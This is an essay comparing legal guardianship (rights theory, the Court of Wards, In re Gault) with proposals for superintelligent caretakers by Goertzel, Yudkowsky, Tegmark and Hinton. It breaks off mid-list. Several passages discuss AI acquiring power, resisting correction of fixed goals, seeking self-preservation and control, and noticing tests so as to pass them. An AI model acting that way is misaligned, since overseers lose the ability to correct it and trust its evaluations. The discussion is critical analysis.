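# Guardianship as a model for protecting humans under superintelligent AI

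## What a guardian, a ward and legal standing are

Guardianship is a legal arrangement that gives one person or body authority to decide for another who is judged unable to protect their own interests. It ordinarily covers young children and adults with conditions such as dementia or a severe intellectual disability. Governments have also claimed a guardian's authority over whole peoples, and some lawyers and philosophers have argued for something like it for animals. These arrangements differ greatly, but in each case the protected party has little power to make others treat them well and depends on other people to fulfil and enforce the duties owed to them.

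Guardianship bears on artificial intelligence because it protects people who cannot protect themselves. People keep their rights partly because they can bargain and resist, for example by suing, striking, voting a government out or leaving. A superintelligence, meaning an AI system that greatly exceeds humans in nearly every intellectual task, might remove most of that leverage, and some writers already propose building one as a caretaker. Could humans then still hold rights that others enforce for them? Courts protect babies, who cannot bargain or resist either, but legal philosophers have long disputed whether what babies have should be called rights, and the dispute is about more than terminology.

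### The terms, in one small lawsuit

In *Rights, Harming and Wronging*, Kurki (2018) gives a simple example in which a woman, Gilly, wrongfully injures a baby, Sam, and owes £5,000 in compensation. Any Western legal system would recognise this kind of debt, but Sam cannot instruct a lawyer, so somebody must act for him.

Sam is a ward, a person for whom someone else has legal authority to decide because he cannot protect his own interests. Lawyers often keep the word for people under a court-appointed guardian, but a parent has similar authority over a baby. Sam's guardian is whoever holds that authority, in this case a parent. Some American states say "conservator", often for a guardian who controls property. Sam lacks capacity, the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision, which the law requires before it treats the decision as his own. Capacity depends on the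 decision, so a child of eight may well have the capacity to choose a haircut but not to settle a lawsuit.

Sam does have standing, the recognised power to bring a claim and be heard as a party, in person or through a representative. In American federal courts, Rule 17(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows a general guardian, a conservator or a similar office-holder to sue for a minor. A child without an appointed representative may sue through a "next friend", a person who brings a case for someone who cannot, or through a "guardian ad litem", whose authority covers only the lawsuit. The Fifth Circuit, a federal court of appeals, uses "next friend" and "guardian ad litem" interchangeably.

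*McKinney v. Kansas Best Pizza, Inc*, a federal case with a 2017 docket number, is an everyday example. Darrien McKinney asked the court to let him act as next friend of his child, identified only as KM, who wanted to bring certain claims but, as a minor, could not. The claims belong to KM even though the father brings them, and the court's order describes KM as the plaintiff.

If Sam wins, his parents will probably control the money, and they will have a fiduciary duty to him. A fiduciary duty requires someone who holds power on another person's behalf to use it loyally and carefully for that person. According to Kurki, in civil-law countries the child holds title to the money and the parent's creditors cannot claim it, while in common-law countries the money would probably go into a trust. Under both systems, the parent must use the money in the child's best interests.

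### Does a baby have rights?

Everyone in the philosophical dispute agrees that Gilly must not hurt babies. They disagree about whether her duty gives Sam anything of his own or is merely about him.

The best-known version of the will theory, or choice theory, comes from the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who held that a right is a power to control another person's duty. A lender has a right to repayment because she can demand the money or forgive the debt, so the borrower's obligation depends on her choice. Giesinger (2019) points out what this means for children, which is that someone who cannot have a choice about a right cannot have the right. Hart accepted this. In "Are There Any Natural Rights?" (1955), an essay he later disavowed, he argued that talk of babies' rights makes "an idle use" of the word, because we can simply say that it is wrong to ill-treat them. He objected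 only to the word, which he thought unnecessary when it just restates somebody's duty.

Like babies, the severely mentally disabled and the comatose have no rights under the will theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights*. Carl Wellman, an American defender of the theory, admitted to "a period of intellectual and emotional crisis" when he saw what it implied, but he kept defending it.

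Neil MacCormick, a Scottish legal philosopher, used children's rights to test theories of rights in "Children's Rights: A Test-Case for Theories of Right" (1976, reprinted in Nino 1992, *Rights*). He took it as plain that every child has a right to care, nurture and, if possible, love, and concluded that a theory with no room for that right must be false. Will theorists had a standard reply, that someone acting for the child holds the power of choice. MacCormick answered that in the central case nobody should have such a power. Morally, no one may release parents from their duty to look after a baby. When a court moves a neglected child to foster parents, it finds someone else to perform the duty but does not excuse the parents, who may still face a penalty.

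The alternative is the interest theory. On MacCormick's account, when we say that everyone in a group has a right to a certain treatment, we assume that the treatment is normally good for each of them, and so important that denying it to any one of them would be wrong. Joseph Raz's version, in "Legal Rights" (1984), also in Nino's collection, is that a person has a right when an interest of theirs is a sufficient ground for holding someone else to be under a duty.

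Hart complained that such a right merely repeats the duty. MacCormick disagreed because he thought the two need different reasons. Sparing taxpayers a later burden might be a reason to feed and house children well, but it could not show that children have a right to that care. They have a right to it only if the reason for providing it is their own good.

MacCormick also found a right that comes before any duty. Under the Succession (Scotland) Act 1964, the children of a person who dies without a valid will acquire a right to inherit at the moment of death, before there is an executor who could owe them anything. He reasoned similarly about care. If the parents die or fail to provide it, the child's right remains, and somebody has to find another way to meet it. This may be the most useful point in his essay for guardianship, because it means that a ward's right does not depend on any one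 guardian.

Kurki challenges will theorists to say whose right Gilly infringed, whom she wronged, and to whom she owes the £5,000. An interest theorist can answer "Sam" each time. Kurki's own definition leads almost automatically to that answer: X holds the right that matches a duty if X is the kind of being that can hold rights, and if a minimally sufficient set of facts for proving a breach includes something typically bad for X. A set is minimally sufficient if it proves the breach and contains nothing superfluous. Suppose the state fails to pay Mary her benefit, and the only grocer in the area loses Mary's business as a result. Proving the breach requires showing that Mary went unpaid, but not that the grocer lost business, so the grocer has no right to the payment. In the same way, a proof that Gilly broke her duty has to include what happened to Sam.

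A will theorist who denies rights to infants will find this case harder to explain. She can say that Gilly wronged Sam without infringing any right of his, but then she needs an account of wrongs that don't involve rights. She can follow Hillel Steiner and assign the right to the child's representative or an official, but then Gilly's offence is against someone other than the baby she hurt, and it is odd that the law keeps the money separate from the parent's property. Or she can say that Gilly owed her duty to nobody, but then there is no reason for anybody to receive £5,000.

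Hart later changed his position. In *Essays on Bentham* (1982) he allowed that infants have legal rights whose powers a representative exercises for them. He argued that the powers still belong to the child because what the child could have done as an adult determines what the representative may do, and because the child takes over the powers on growing up without anyone having to transfer them. This account fits Sam but not a person who will never gain capacity, and Kurki thinks Hart probably meant to leave such people out. On that reading, a ward's rights depend on the prospect of one day ceasing to be a ward. If Hart meant to include people who will never gain capacity, then a pet with a trust fund, which some American states permit, also has rights, and the will plays little part in the will theory.

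Philosophers still disagree about what rights do for their holders, a question that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on rights calls much more contentious than the question of their form. The interest theory is nonetheless clearly the better description of how courts treat injured children, but the will theory is right about how much the ward lacks. MacCormick conceded that adults can normally waive or enforce their rights as they please, and he explained this by the liberal principle that people are the best judges of their own good. The law doesn't presume this of young children, so someone else decides what Sam's interests are, and Sam may not recognise the result as a benefit. MacCormick's examples were the rights to discipline and to a safe environment, which children regularly experience as the opposite of rights.

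### Three positions a protected being can hold

A person or thing can be the object of other people's duties without having any claim. The law forbids the owner of a listed church to knock it down, but if the authorities choose not to act, the church cannot bring a case. The jurist Hans Kelsen called a right that consists solely in someone else's obligation a "reflex right", and considered the concept superfluous in an exact description of the law. In his early work, H. L. A. Hart held that babies have no claim either, however strict other people's duties towards them.

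Sam and KM are better off, because each is a party whom a court hears through a representative. Some theorists had held that a right-holder must understand what a right is and be able to start legal proceedings unaided. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg disagreed in *The Rights of Animals and Future Generations*. He argued that small children plainly have legal rights, which courts enforce without difficulty, and that they start proceedings through proxies with the power to speak in their names.

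The weak point is the proxy, because adults decide who will represent the child. In the Fifth Circuit case, one party, Cornerstone, argued that several children were already represented by their mother, and that the trial court had never properly asked whether Tommie Rice should replace her as next friend. The appeal court noted that federal judges generally cannot appoint a guardian ad litem for a child who already has a representative acceptable under state law. The rule published by the North Dakota Courts is looser and lets a judge appoint one even for a child with a general guardian, presumably for cases where the guardian's interests conflict with the child's.

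An adult of ordinary capacity acts for herself in court. She chooses whether to sue, what to ask for and when to stop. The line between her position and Sam's is debatable. *The (Dis)Ability of Child Rights?* draws on the disability rights movement to argue for a stronger legal personhood for children, and criticizes the usual debate for dwelling on their legal disability and lack of agency. One person can also have different positions in different matters. For example, a teenager may speak for herself about where she will live while her father manages her damages.

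### Four questions to ask of any guardianship

To judge how well the arrangement works, we need to ask four questions besides which position the ward holds. They apply to a baby's £5,000 as much as to a nation under foreign administration.

1. By what standard do others decide? Sam's parents must do what is best for him. For an adult who once had settled views, a court may instead ask what she would have chosen.

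2. Who can enforce the duty? Raz pointed out that there are good practical reasons for leaving lawsuits to right-holders, who have the motive to sue and the best access to evidence. A ward cannot use that advantage alone. Raz also observed that some legal rights have no enforcement behind them: if a country's highest court hears an appeal it has no right to hear, nobody can take legal action to stop it. Wellman, in "Upholding Legal Rights" (1975), argued that fear of punishment is only a small part of what keeps any right secure. Officials and bystanders have to use powers that they are mostly free not to use, and reluctant obedience will not produce that. An adult whose rights are under attack can at least make a nuisance of herself until somebody acts. Sam depends entirely on people who are willing to act without his asking.

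3. What may the ward still decide? If the law tests capacity decision by decision, a ward keeps every choice they can actually make. If it attaches incapacity to a status, such as being under eighteen or having a certain diagnosis, the ward can lose choices that they are quite able to handle.

4. How does the status end? Sam need only wait, because he will come of age without having to persuade anyone. An adult under guardianship usually needs restoration, a court order that ends the guardianship and returns the ward's rights, and has to seek it from a legal system that has already found them unable to decide for themselves.

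## Proposals for a superintelligent caretaker

Several AI researchers have proposed putting humanity in the care of a superintelligence. They call it a nanny or a mother, but a lawyer would call it a guardian, because it would have authority over humans and the job of using that authority for their good. The proposals differ on how much humans would still decide and whether the arrangement would ever end.

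### An AI nanny

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel wrote the fullest specification of an AI caretaker. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) proposed a machine to protect people from their own technology while they work out how to manage the Singularity, the point at which AI far beyond human ability transforms the world.

He began his argument with pessimism about the alternatives. Small groups can do more and more damage with less money and education, and he asked readers to imagine a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young scientists teaming up with terrorists. He thought government regulators were too slow to keep up. If the United States gave up AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology, he expected China and Russia to take advantage rather than do the same. Nobody knew how to build a vastly superhuman AI that would stay friendly as it rewrote itself.

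So he proposed something he considered easier. The nanny would be only mildly superhuman, by which he meant perhaps as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would draw on surveillance systems covering the whole world, online and off, and would control a huge force of robots, with links to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automated systems in people's homes. Its programmers would give it these goals:

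- a strong inhibition against changing its goals
- a strong inhibition against rapidly changing its own intelligence
- a mandate to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years
- a mandate to help abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of useful goods such as food and housing
- a mandate to prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals
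- a strong inhibition against actions whose results a strong majority of humans would oppose, if they knew of them in advance
- a mandate to keep an open mind when intelligent, thoughtful humans suggest that it has misread its goals

Goertzel chose the word "nanny" because a nanny looks after children while they grow up and then leaves. The handover goal doesn't quite fit the metaphor, because the nanny gives control to a more intelligent AI and not to the grown-up children. He hoped that people would use the two centuries to learn what sort of successor they wanted, so they might have a large say in it. Under guardianship law, though, this handover would appoint a new guardian and would not itself restore the wards' rights.

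The majority goal is also weaker than a vote, because the nanny only predicts what people would think of an action they may never hear about. Even a correct prediction protects only a strong majority, so a mistreated tenth of humanity would get no protection from this goal. The last goal on the list gives humans something like a right to be heard, but the nanny decides who counts as thoughtful and whether they have a point.

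Goertzel's case for building an AI nanny had five premises. Four were empirical, and he thought them likely but not certain: nobody can practicably halt technological progress; progress lets people do greater damage with fewer resources; humans will be less and less able to monitor that progress; and a nanny is significantly easier to build than an AI with a predictably high chance of launching a good Singularity. The fifth was a value judgment, that a permanent or very long restraint on new technologies would be undesirable, and it is the only premise that supports making the nanny temporary. Goertzel's follow-up paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also considers a nanny built to prevent the Singularity permanently.

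Goertzel spends much of the essay answering critics, with uneven success. When critics objected that a nanny would require a world government, he replied "yes it would … sort of". Either one party would install it without anyone else's permission, or the great powers would have to cooperate far more than they do now, and he found both conceivable. His answer to how the nanny would notice someone building a smarter rival describes ordinary custodial guardianship, with all of humanity as the wards. He told readers to picture a friendly, highly intelligent person supervising a room full of chimps or of "intellectually challenged" people.

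Other critics asked why the nanny wouldn't turn itself into a dictator. Goertzel answered that power corrupts people because of human psychology, and that an AI built to pursue certain goals has no reason to become greedy. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had argued that AI systems would tend to seek resources and power, but Goertzel thought this applied mainly to AIs competing with rough equals. Goertzel overlooks his own requirement that the nanny stay more powerful than any rival for up to 200 years. To do that, it must acquire and defend power whether or not it is greedy.

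He suggested that people could launch the nanny again for another couple of centuries if the hard problems remained unsolved after the first 200 years. He warned its makers against hiding a password that made it obey them alone, because other people might torture them to get it. He also recommended an open, international and democratic development process. If someone noticed a fatal flaw just after the launch, when nobody could undo it, his only answer was "Oops." He agreed that the idea was odious, but thought government was too, and asked for a less odious alternative that was still moderately realistic.

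Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon disputed that a nanny would be easier to build, because making one safe would mean solving most of the problems involved in making any superintelligence safe. They are probably right. Goertzel's design avoids the hard problem of keeping an AI's goals constant while it rewrites itself into something far more intelligent. But somebody still has to state the goals well enough to trust the world to them, and a nanny that resists changing its goals will also preserve any errors in them. Goertzel called this "a tough problem, without a perfect solution". His safeguard was the open-mindedness goal, but he conceded that the nanny might misinterpret that goal too.

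### What people would want if they knew more

The main rival to Goertzel's plan came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). Goertzel thought it would need astounding breakthroughs in mathematics and science. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) asked what a superintelligence should aim at and looked for a way to refer the question back to humanity. He thought that programmers who gave an AI a few great moral principles would lose everything they had forgotten to include, and might get an AI that kept people from harm by restricting their liberty.

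In Yudkowsky's first example, a man called Fred has to choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A respects his decision but disregards what Yudkowsky calls his volition, here meaning what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was. A helper could tell him where it is, let him look inside, quietly move the diamond, or leave him to learn from the mistake.

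The AI would extrapolate much further than this, working out what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they want to be, and had matured together. It would then act where many people's extrapolated wishes agreed. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to consider how strong and settled a preference was as well as how many people held it, so a strong and settled preference of 10% of humanity might counter a weak and muddled one of 60%. He also wanted the AI to need less agreement to stop something people would regret than to steer them towards a particular future. If the results were too chaotic, the young AI was to call a programmer or shut down instead of guessing.

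He used "distance" to mean how far an extrapolation strays from the person it started with. Fred would readily agree with a short-distance conclusion once someone explained it. Fred would need long education and argument before a medium-distance conclusion seemed obvious, and the present Fred could make no sense of a long-distance one.

Extrapolated volition is closest to the legal standard of substituted judgment, which requires a decision-maker to choose what the ward would have chosen. A court applying that standard to a woman with dementia can look at how she lived and what she used to say. There is no such record for extrapolated volition, because the only evidence of the values people would come to hold if they were wiser is the AI's own prediction.

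Yudkowsky thought it dangerous for humans to override one another's choices. He wrote that a person helping a friend should not go beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because people extrapolate badly and are too eager to meddle in others' lives "for their own good". If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should not go ahead. Yudkowsky called the exceptions that society recognises, such as parents deciding for their children, dangerous. But he did not hold a superintelligence to the same rule. He saw little moral difference between a genie shooting its owner and a genie granting the owner's fatal wish after the owner has dismissed its warning.

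The exemption makes sense if the AI predicts far better than any friend could and has no urge to meddle, but Fred cannot check either condition. At medium distance, he will disagree with the extrapolation whether it is correct, mistaken or self-serving.

Yudkowsky tried to build the remedy into the AI's goal. If people's extrapolated volitions rejected the arrangement, the AI would replace itself with something they preferred, or shut down. He saw it as an advantage that humanity would never turn its destiny over to "an external god". He also expected a gradual switch to direct voting as people became wise enough for their decisions to match their volitions. This switch resembles a child's coming of age more than anything in Goertzel's plan does. Until then, the AI could overrule a person's present decision if their future self would predictably be horrified by it.

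He considered adding a human check, a "Last Judge" chosen for broad-mindedness who would look at the predicted outcome and approve or reject it. He was unsure about it, because a good future might still shock the judge. For example, many Americans of 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage if they had been shown the America of 2000.

Yudkowsky also asked why the AI should not simply follow each person's own volition. He answered with the cases of infants, people with brain damage and people with Alzheimer's disease, largely the same people the will theory of rights leaves out. A six-month-old baby has no idea that it will become an adult; that information is found only in its genes and its parents' minds. If the AI extrapolated the baby's mind alone, the result might not be human at all. He therefore wanted everyone else's wishes to count too, at least at first, although he admitted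 that the moral answer was not obvious. He presented the scheme as a starting point that humanity could rewrite, and warned that he might scrap it within a year.

Four years later, in a blog post, Yudkowsky discussed a fictional guardianship that works rather well. The Culture, in the novels of Iain M. Banks, is a civilization run by enormous artificial intelligences called Minds. Its human citizens are healthy and good-looking, live for about four hundred years, and ask a Mind how to get what they want. Yudkowsky objected that the Minds had taken over as the main characters, not that they meddle with people, which they also do. They could do everything better than the humans could, including the charitable work abroad by which the Culture justifies its comfort. He compared them to Aslan, the lion who defeats the witch in C. S. Lewis's first Narnia book while the four children tag along.

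He would have preferred people to grow into Minds themselves, at their own pace, before anyone created new and more powerful minds alongside them. It is hard to say how many people share that preference, and one reader replied by asking to be sent to the Culture. Still, his complaint would apply even to a guardian that never abused anybody, so no safeguard against abuse could address it.

### Open and hidden rulers

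Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) describes a dozen possible futures, including several in which humans live under an AI's authority. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises them for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced technology.

Under the "benevolent dictator", everyone knows that an AI runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people think this is good. Humans do not make the rules, and the minority who dislike the arrangement must follow them too. The "protector god" is nearly all-knowing and all-powerful, and hides so well that many humans doubt it exists. It intervenes only in ways that preserve their feeling of controlling their own destiny. Its subjects probably decide more in daily life than the dictator's do, but each decision stands only because the AI allows it. People cannot petition or resist a ruler they don't believe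 in, so the protector god's subjects are worse off than the dictator's if the AI makes a mistake.

The "zookeeper" keeps some humans alive, but they feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. They fully understand their situation but have no power over it. Tegmark's "gatekeeper" may leave people the most to decide, since it interferes only as much as it must to prevent anyone from building a second superintelligence. But it also permanently stops technological progress, the outcome Goertzel's fifth premise was meant to rule out.

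### Hinton's AI mothers

The best-known recent proposal comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI. At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that any smart AI would quickly develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He therefore did not expect humans to keep AI submissive, and wanted developers to give it "maternal instincts". The only example he knew of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one was "a mother being controlled by her baby".

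He continued to make the proposal in 2026. At the DiscoveryX conference in Toronto, according to BetaKit, he said that developers must make AIs care more about humans than about themselves, and that only such AIs would protect people from rogue ones. On one slide, he hoped that these AI mothers would want humans to realise "their full but rather limited potential". He had already called for a ban on developing superintelligence, but in Toronto he argued that more powerful AI was inevitable and described the maternal proposal as "the best I can do here, so far".

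He also presented it at Starmus, a science festival in Tenerife. According to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, he explained there that a mother is far more capable than her baby, but the baby's crying can determine what she does because her instinct pushes her to attend to it.

A baby's cry gets his mother's attention, but it doesn't control her, because she decides how to respond. She may feed him, or conclude that he is tired and put him to bed, and he cannot overrule her. If she didn't care about him, crying would achieve nothing. An employer, by contrast, can get work even out of someone who dislikes him, because he can stop paying. Hinton has drawn the same contrast. Boran (2026), in *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, quotes him as preferring mothers to assistants because you can fire an assistant but "you can't fire your mother". People do not control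 a caretaker they cannot dismiss. Boran also recalls Hinton's warning that a superintelligence could manage humans as an adult manages a three-year-old, with the digital equivalent of sweets. The adult in that example uses the child's wants to control him.

The remaining, more modest claim is that someone weak can do well in the hands of someone much stronger who cares about them. Babies are good evidence for this. But the law does not rely on parental instinct alone to protect them, and a court can place a neglected child with foster parents. Perhaps one of Hinton's caring AIs could step in when another failed, but humans would then depend on the second AI's concern instead of the first's.

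Babies also grow up, and when H. L. A. Hart eventually accepted that infants have legal rights, he tied those rights to the adults who would later take them over. The humans in Hinton's proposal have limited potential and may have no such future. Hinton seems aware of the problem. At Starmus he questioned whether intelligence should decide who deserves rights, and remarked that people deny chickens rights because they think themselves cleverer.

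Hinton's proposal also has to work for an AI that can edit its own code. He argues that a mother might wish she could sleep through the crying but would not want to lose her maternal instinct, because she knows that the baby would suffer. This resembles Goertzel's reply about dictators and is reasonable, since an AI that cares about people has a reason to go on caring. But it explains only how a good disposition might last, not how to produce one. An AI with a slightly wrong disposition would have the same reason to keep it, and Yudkowsky had long worried that an AI with a fixed goal would let nobody correct it. Testing also may not show whether an AI has the right instinct. In Tenerife, Hinton warned of a "Volkswagen effect", named after the carmaker that cheated on emissions tests, in which an AI notices that it is being tested and changes its behaviour to pass.

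Boran cites the philosopher Paul Thagard's objection that human maternal instincts depend on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. On this view, a machine could at best simulate caring, and Boran adds that a simulation guarantees nothing once incentives change. The objection does not seem decisive, because Hinton needs an AI that reliably acts for people's good, and it might conceivably do so without hormones. But it weakens his evidence, since his one example of the arrangement working depends on a body that no AI has.

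The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, a longtime friend of Hinton's, objects to the role itself. According to Boran, she publicly rejected his framing and called for "human-centred AI" that preserves human dignity and agency. Her objection holds even if the mothers work as Hinton hopes, because a well-loved baby still doesn't run its own life. Hinton accepts that loss because he sees no other way to survive: "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me." If those are the only two options, survival has to come before dignity and agency. But he has not ruled out others, such as the ban on superintelligence that he himself has called for.

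Boran objects that the metaphor is sexist, whatever Hinton intended, because it treats care as feminine and self-sacrifice as natural to women. She also thinks it distracts from the small, privileged group of people who build these systems and the companies that pay them. She would rather have governance and accountability than a machine that people imagine as selfless.

### Rules for today's assistants

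Companies that build current AI systems have already had to take a position on paternalism, on a much smaller scale. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and the company uses it to train them. The values it lists for Claude to weigh include individual wellbeing and people's autonomy and right to self-determination. These can conflict when a user wants help with something that is bad for her, a problem that guardians and courts face regularly.

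OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, its formal framework for how its models should behave. When OpenAI announced an earlier revision, it said that one part explains how a model balances a user's autonomy with precautions against facilitating harm or abuse. It also embraced "intellectual freedom", the idea that AI should let people explore, debate and create without arbitrary restrictions. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds the political aim that neither the benefits of AI nor control over it should end up with a few people. Goertzel's nanny would be hard to reconcile with that aim, particularly if one party installed it without asking.

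Both companies are writing rules for systems that a user can still stop using. If a chatbot lectures someone about her diet, she can close the window without relying on the company's rules.

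## The state as guardian: from the Court of Wards to In re Gault

From 1540 until the English Civil War, the Crown's Court of Wards sold the guardianship of children whose landowning fathers had died. The Crown also claimed a duty to look after people who could not look after themselves. Lawyers call this doctrine parens patriae, Latin for "parent of the country". American judges later relied on it to confine children without a trial.

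### How the Crown sold its wards

Wardship came from the feudal system that followed the Norman Conquest of 1066. The king's direct tenants held their land in return for services, usually military, and a child could not fight. When a tenant died leaving an underage heir, the king therefore took the income from the land and custody of the child, who was supposed to train as a knight. The king also chose whom the child married, to keep the land away from his enemies. Bottomley (2023), in *Institutional Change and Property Rights before the Industrial Revolution*, explains that these rights fell largely into disuse once kings could hire soldiers. Henry VII revived them for the revenue.

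Landowners could avoid wardship by leaving their land to a trust, then called a "use", for the heir's benefit. Henry VIII asked the Commons to limit these trusts and they declined, so the Crown challenged those of Lord Dacre, a peer who had just died with an underage heir. The judges were split five to five until the Lord Chancellor counted one who "spoke so low" on the king's side. The ruling put nearly every landed title in England in doubt, and Parliament gave way. From 1540, at least a third of any estate that included land held by military service had to descend directly to the heir, leaving that share open to the Crown's claims. Parliament set up the Court of Wards the same year and soon added "Liveries" to its name.

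According to the National Archives' *Records of the Court of Wards and Liveries*, the process began when a tenant died leaving a young heir, or slightly earlier if a would-be guardian told officials that the tenant was about to die. A local jury then established what land the dead man had held, on what terms, and how old the heir was. If the heir was under age (21 for a boy, 14 for a girl) and any of the land carried an obligation of military service, the court sold the ward's "body and marriage", meaning custody and the right to arrange the ward's marriage. It leased out the Crown's share of the land, to the same buyer or to someone else. On coming of age, the heir had to pay for livery, which was permission to take over the inheritance.

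Land held for money rents, a tenure called socage, was exempt from wardship, so officials had an incentive to find that land was not socage. In 1638 a Westmorland jury twice found that Henry Kitchin's land was outside the king's claim. The court summoned jurors to London, a round trip of at least thirty days, and finally directed the jury to find for the king "without hearing of any evidence at all to the contrary", which it did. Bottomley estimates that wardship affected one in nine successions among landed families in the generation before 1543, and a quarter in the court's last thirty years of peacetime business.

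Little of the money reached the Crown. The court's net revenue stayed at about £10,000 to £15,000 a year until 1612, although prices had risen and the number of estates in wardship had more than doubled. Lord Burghley, Elizabeth I's chief minister, ran the court from 1561 to 1598. A note in his secretary's handwriting lists payments of over £3,100 for eleven wardships, but the court's books record only £906 for them. The note ends with an instruction to burn it, so Bottomley seems right to conclude that the payments were bribes to Burghley.

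Buyers expected to recover their costs from the child. In 1634 a London lawyer bought Robert Eyre for about £67 plus fees, then sold him back to his family for £400 plus all expenses. Charles Bussy bought Dorothy Dethicke and her estate in 1595 for about £53. John Harpur then paid £867 for her and married her to his youngest son, who acquired her land through the marriage.

Wards had legal protections, but these were weak in practice. A county official could inspect their land every year, and they could sue a guardian for "waste", such as felling the timber or exhausting the soil. Yet one stepfather who cut down wood worth £2,500 paid his ward only £13 in damages and the court a fine of £3. In the first half of 1636 the court issued fourteen injunctions against waste, apparently none of them against a guardian. Bottomley admits that direct evidence of waste by guardians is hard to find, although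 two Venetian ambassadors, eighty years apart, reported that wards came of age to find their estates ruined. The shortage of lawsuits doesn't show that guardians behaved well, because a ward who sued would have faced a powerful opponent and heavy legal costs in the court that had sold his wardship.

Under the early Stuart kings the court sold a larger share of wards to their own relatives, up from 20% of recorded sales in 1547–53 to 70% in 1640–41. The children were probably better cared for, but their families paid heavily to keep them. In Somerset the average price rose from about three times the yearly income of the ward's land to almost twelve times. *The Caroline Court of Wards and Liveries, 1625-41* (Jervis, 2011) gives the court's net income as £36,731 in 1625 and £83,085 in 1639.

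Those families had seats in Parliament. The Earl of Clarendon, a royalist statesman and historian whom Jervis quotes, wrote that the higher charges infuriated the rich, who saw a law meant for their protection "now applied to their destruction". Parliament abolished the court in 1646, and a statute of 1660 confirmed the abolition and gave Charles II the excise, a tax on goods, in compensation. *Post-Restoration Landownership* (Roebuck, 2014) says the abolition removed a substantial grievance against the Crown. That grievance was mostly held by adults, who disliked the cost and whose land was worth less because of wardship. The wards benefited because their interests happened to match those of people who could vote.

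### From Chancery to the reform school

The Court of Wards had also taken in five to seven landowners a year with mental disabilities, whether or not their land carried military service. The Crown claimed custody of them as father of the country. This protective claim survived the end of feudal wardship, and Chancery, the court that dealt with trusts and guardians, extended it to children. In *Eyre v Shaftesbury* (1722), a dispute between the young Earl of Shaftesbury's mother and the guardian named in his father's will, the judges treated the care of all infants as the king's responsibility, which Chancery exercised for him. In *Wellesley v Beaufort* (1827), Lord Chancellor Eldon used the power against a living father, refusing William Wellesley custody of his children because of his immoral conduct. Eldon said that Chancery usually confined itself to children with property only because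 it had no means of supporting the others. These cases were contests between adults with lawyers, who could dispute what Chancery proposed to do.

American courts applied the doctrine to poorer children with less argument. Philadelphia's House of Refuge, founded in 1826, took in children charged with or convicted of crimes, according to *Ex Parte Crouse*, an encyclopedia article on the refuge's best-known case. Mary Ann Crouse was there because her mother had told a justice of the peace that she could not control the girl. Her father sought a writ of habeas corpus, which requires a custodian to justify holding someone, and argued that the state could not detain his daughter without a jury trial.

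The Pennsylvania Supreme Court unanimously rejected his claim in 1839. *American Constitutionalism*, by Gillman, Graber and Whittington, reprints the core of the court's short opinion. "The House of Refuge is not a prison, but a school", the judges wrote, and every school restrains its pupils. They reasoned that parents normally bring up children because few others would do it better, but that the community, as "common guardian", may replace parents who are incompetent or corrupt. Mary Ann, they said, had been on a course that "must have ended in confirmed depravity", so releasing her would be cruel. But a trial could have tested whether she was on that course, and the judges instead assumed that she was and used the assumption to argue that she didn't need a trial.

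Maryland's highest court endorsed this reasoning in *Roth v. House of Refuge* (1869). Illinois judges rejected it in *People ex rel. O'Connell v. Turner* (1870). They required the superintendent of Chicago's reform school to justify holding a boy who had committed no crime, then ordered the boy's release.

Illinois nevertheless passed the first juvenile court statute in 1899, and every other state eventually followed. Justice Abe Fortas described the reformers' thinking in the U.S. Supreme Court's *In re Gault* (1967). The reformers were appalled that adult courts gave children long sentences and jailed them with hardened criminals. They wanted a fatherly judge to ask how a child had got into trouble and what would help, and they saw no use for the rules of criminal procedure in doing so. They argued that a child has a right "not to liberty but to custody". In their view, if the parents fail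 to provide custody, the state may supply it without taking anything away, since the child had no liberty to lose.

### Gerald Gault's telephone call

On the morning of 8 June 1964, the sheriff of Gila County, Arizona, took fifteen-year-old Gerald Gault and his friend Ronald Lewis into custody after a neighbour, Mrs. Cook, complained about a lewd telephone call. Gerald was already on probation for being with a boy who had stolen a wallet. His parents were at work, and nobody left them a message. When his mother got home at about six, she sent his older brother out to look for him.

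At a hearing the next day, nobody took an oath or kept a record. The probation officer said in the petition only that Gerald was a delinquent minor who needed the court's protection, and Gerald's family did not see it until August. His mother recalled him saying that he had dialled the number and handed the telephone to Ronald, but the judge recalled him admitting to one of the lewd remarks. At a second hearing on 15 June, Mrs. Gault asked for Mrs. Cook to come and say which boy had done the talking. Judge McGhee said Mrs. Cook didn't have to be there, and he never spoke to her himself. He committed Gerald to the State Industrial School until he turned 21, unless he was released sooner. For the same offence, an adult would have faced a fine of $5 to $50 or at most two months in jail.

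Arizona allowed no appeal in juvenile cases, so the Gaults petitioned for habeas corpus. Under cross-examination, McGhee said he thought the call amounted to disturbing the peace but could not name the section of the law. He had also considered Gerald "habitually involved in immoral matters", partly because of a report two years earlier that he had stolen a baseball glove. That report had never led to a hearing.

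The Arizona courts upheld the commitment, and the U.S. Supreme Court reversed them. When a finding of delinquency may lead to confinement, it held, the Constitution requires:

- written notice of the specific charges to the child and parents, early enough to prepare
- advice that the child may have a lawyer, whom the state must provide if the family cannot afford one
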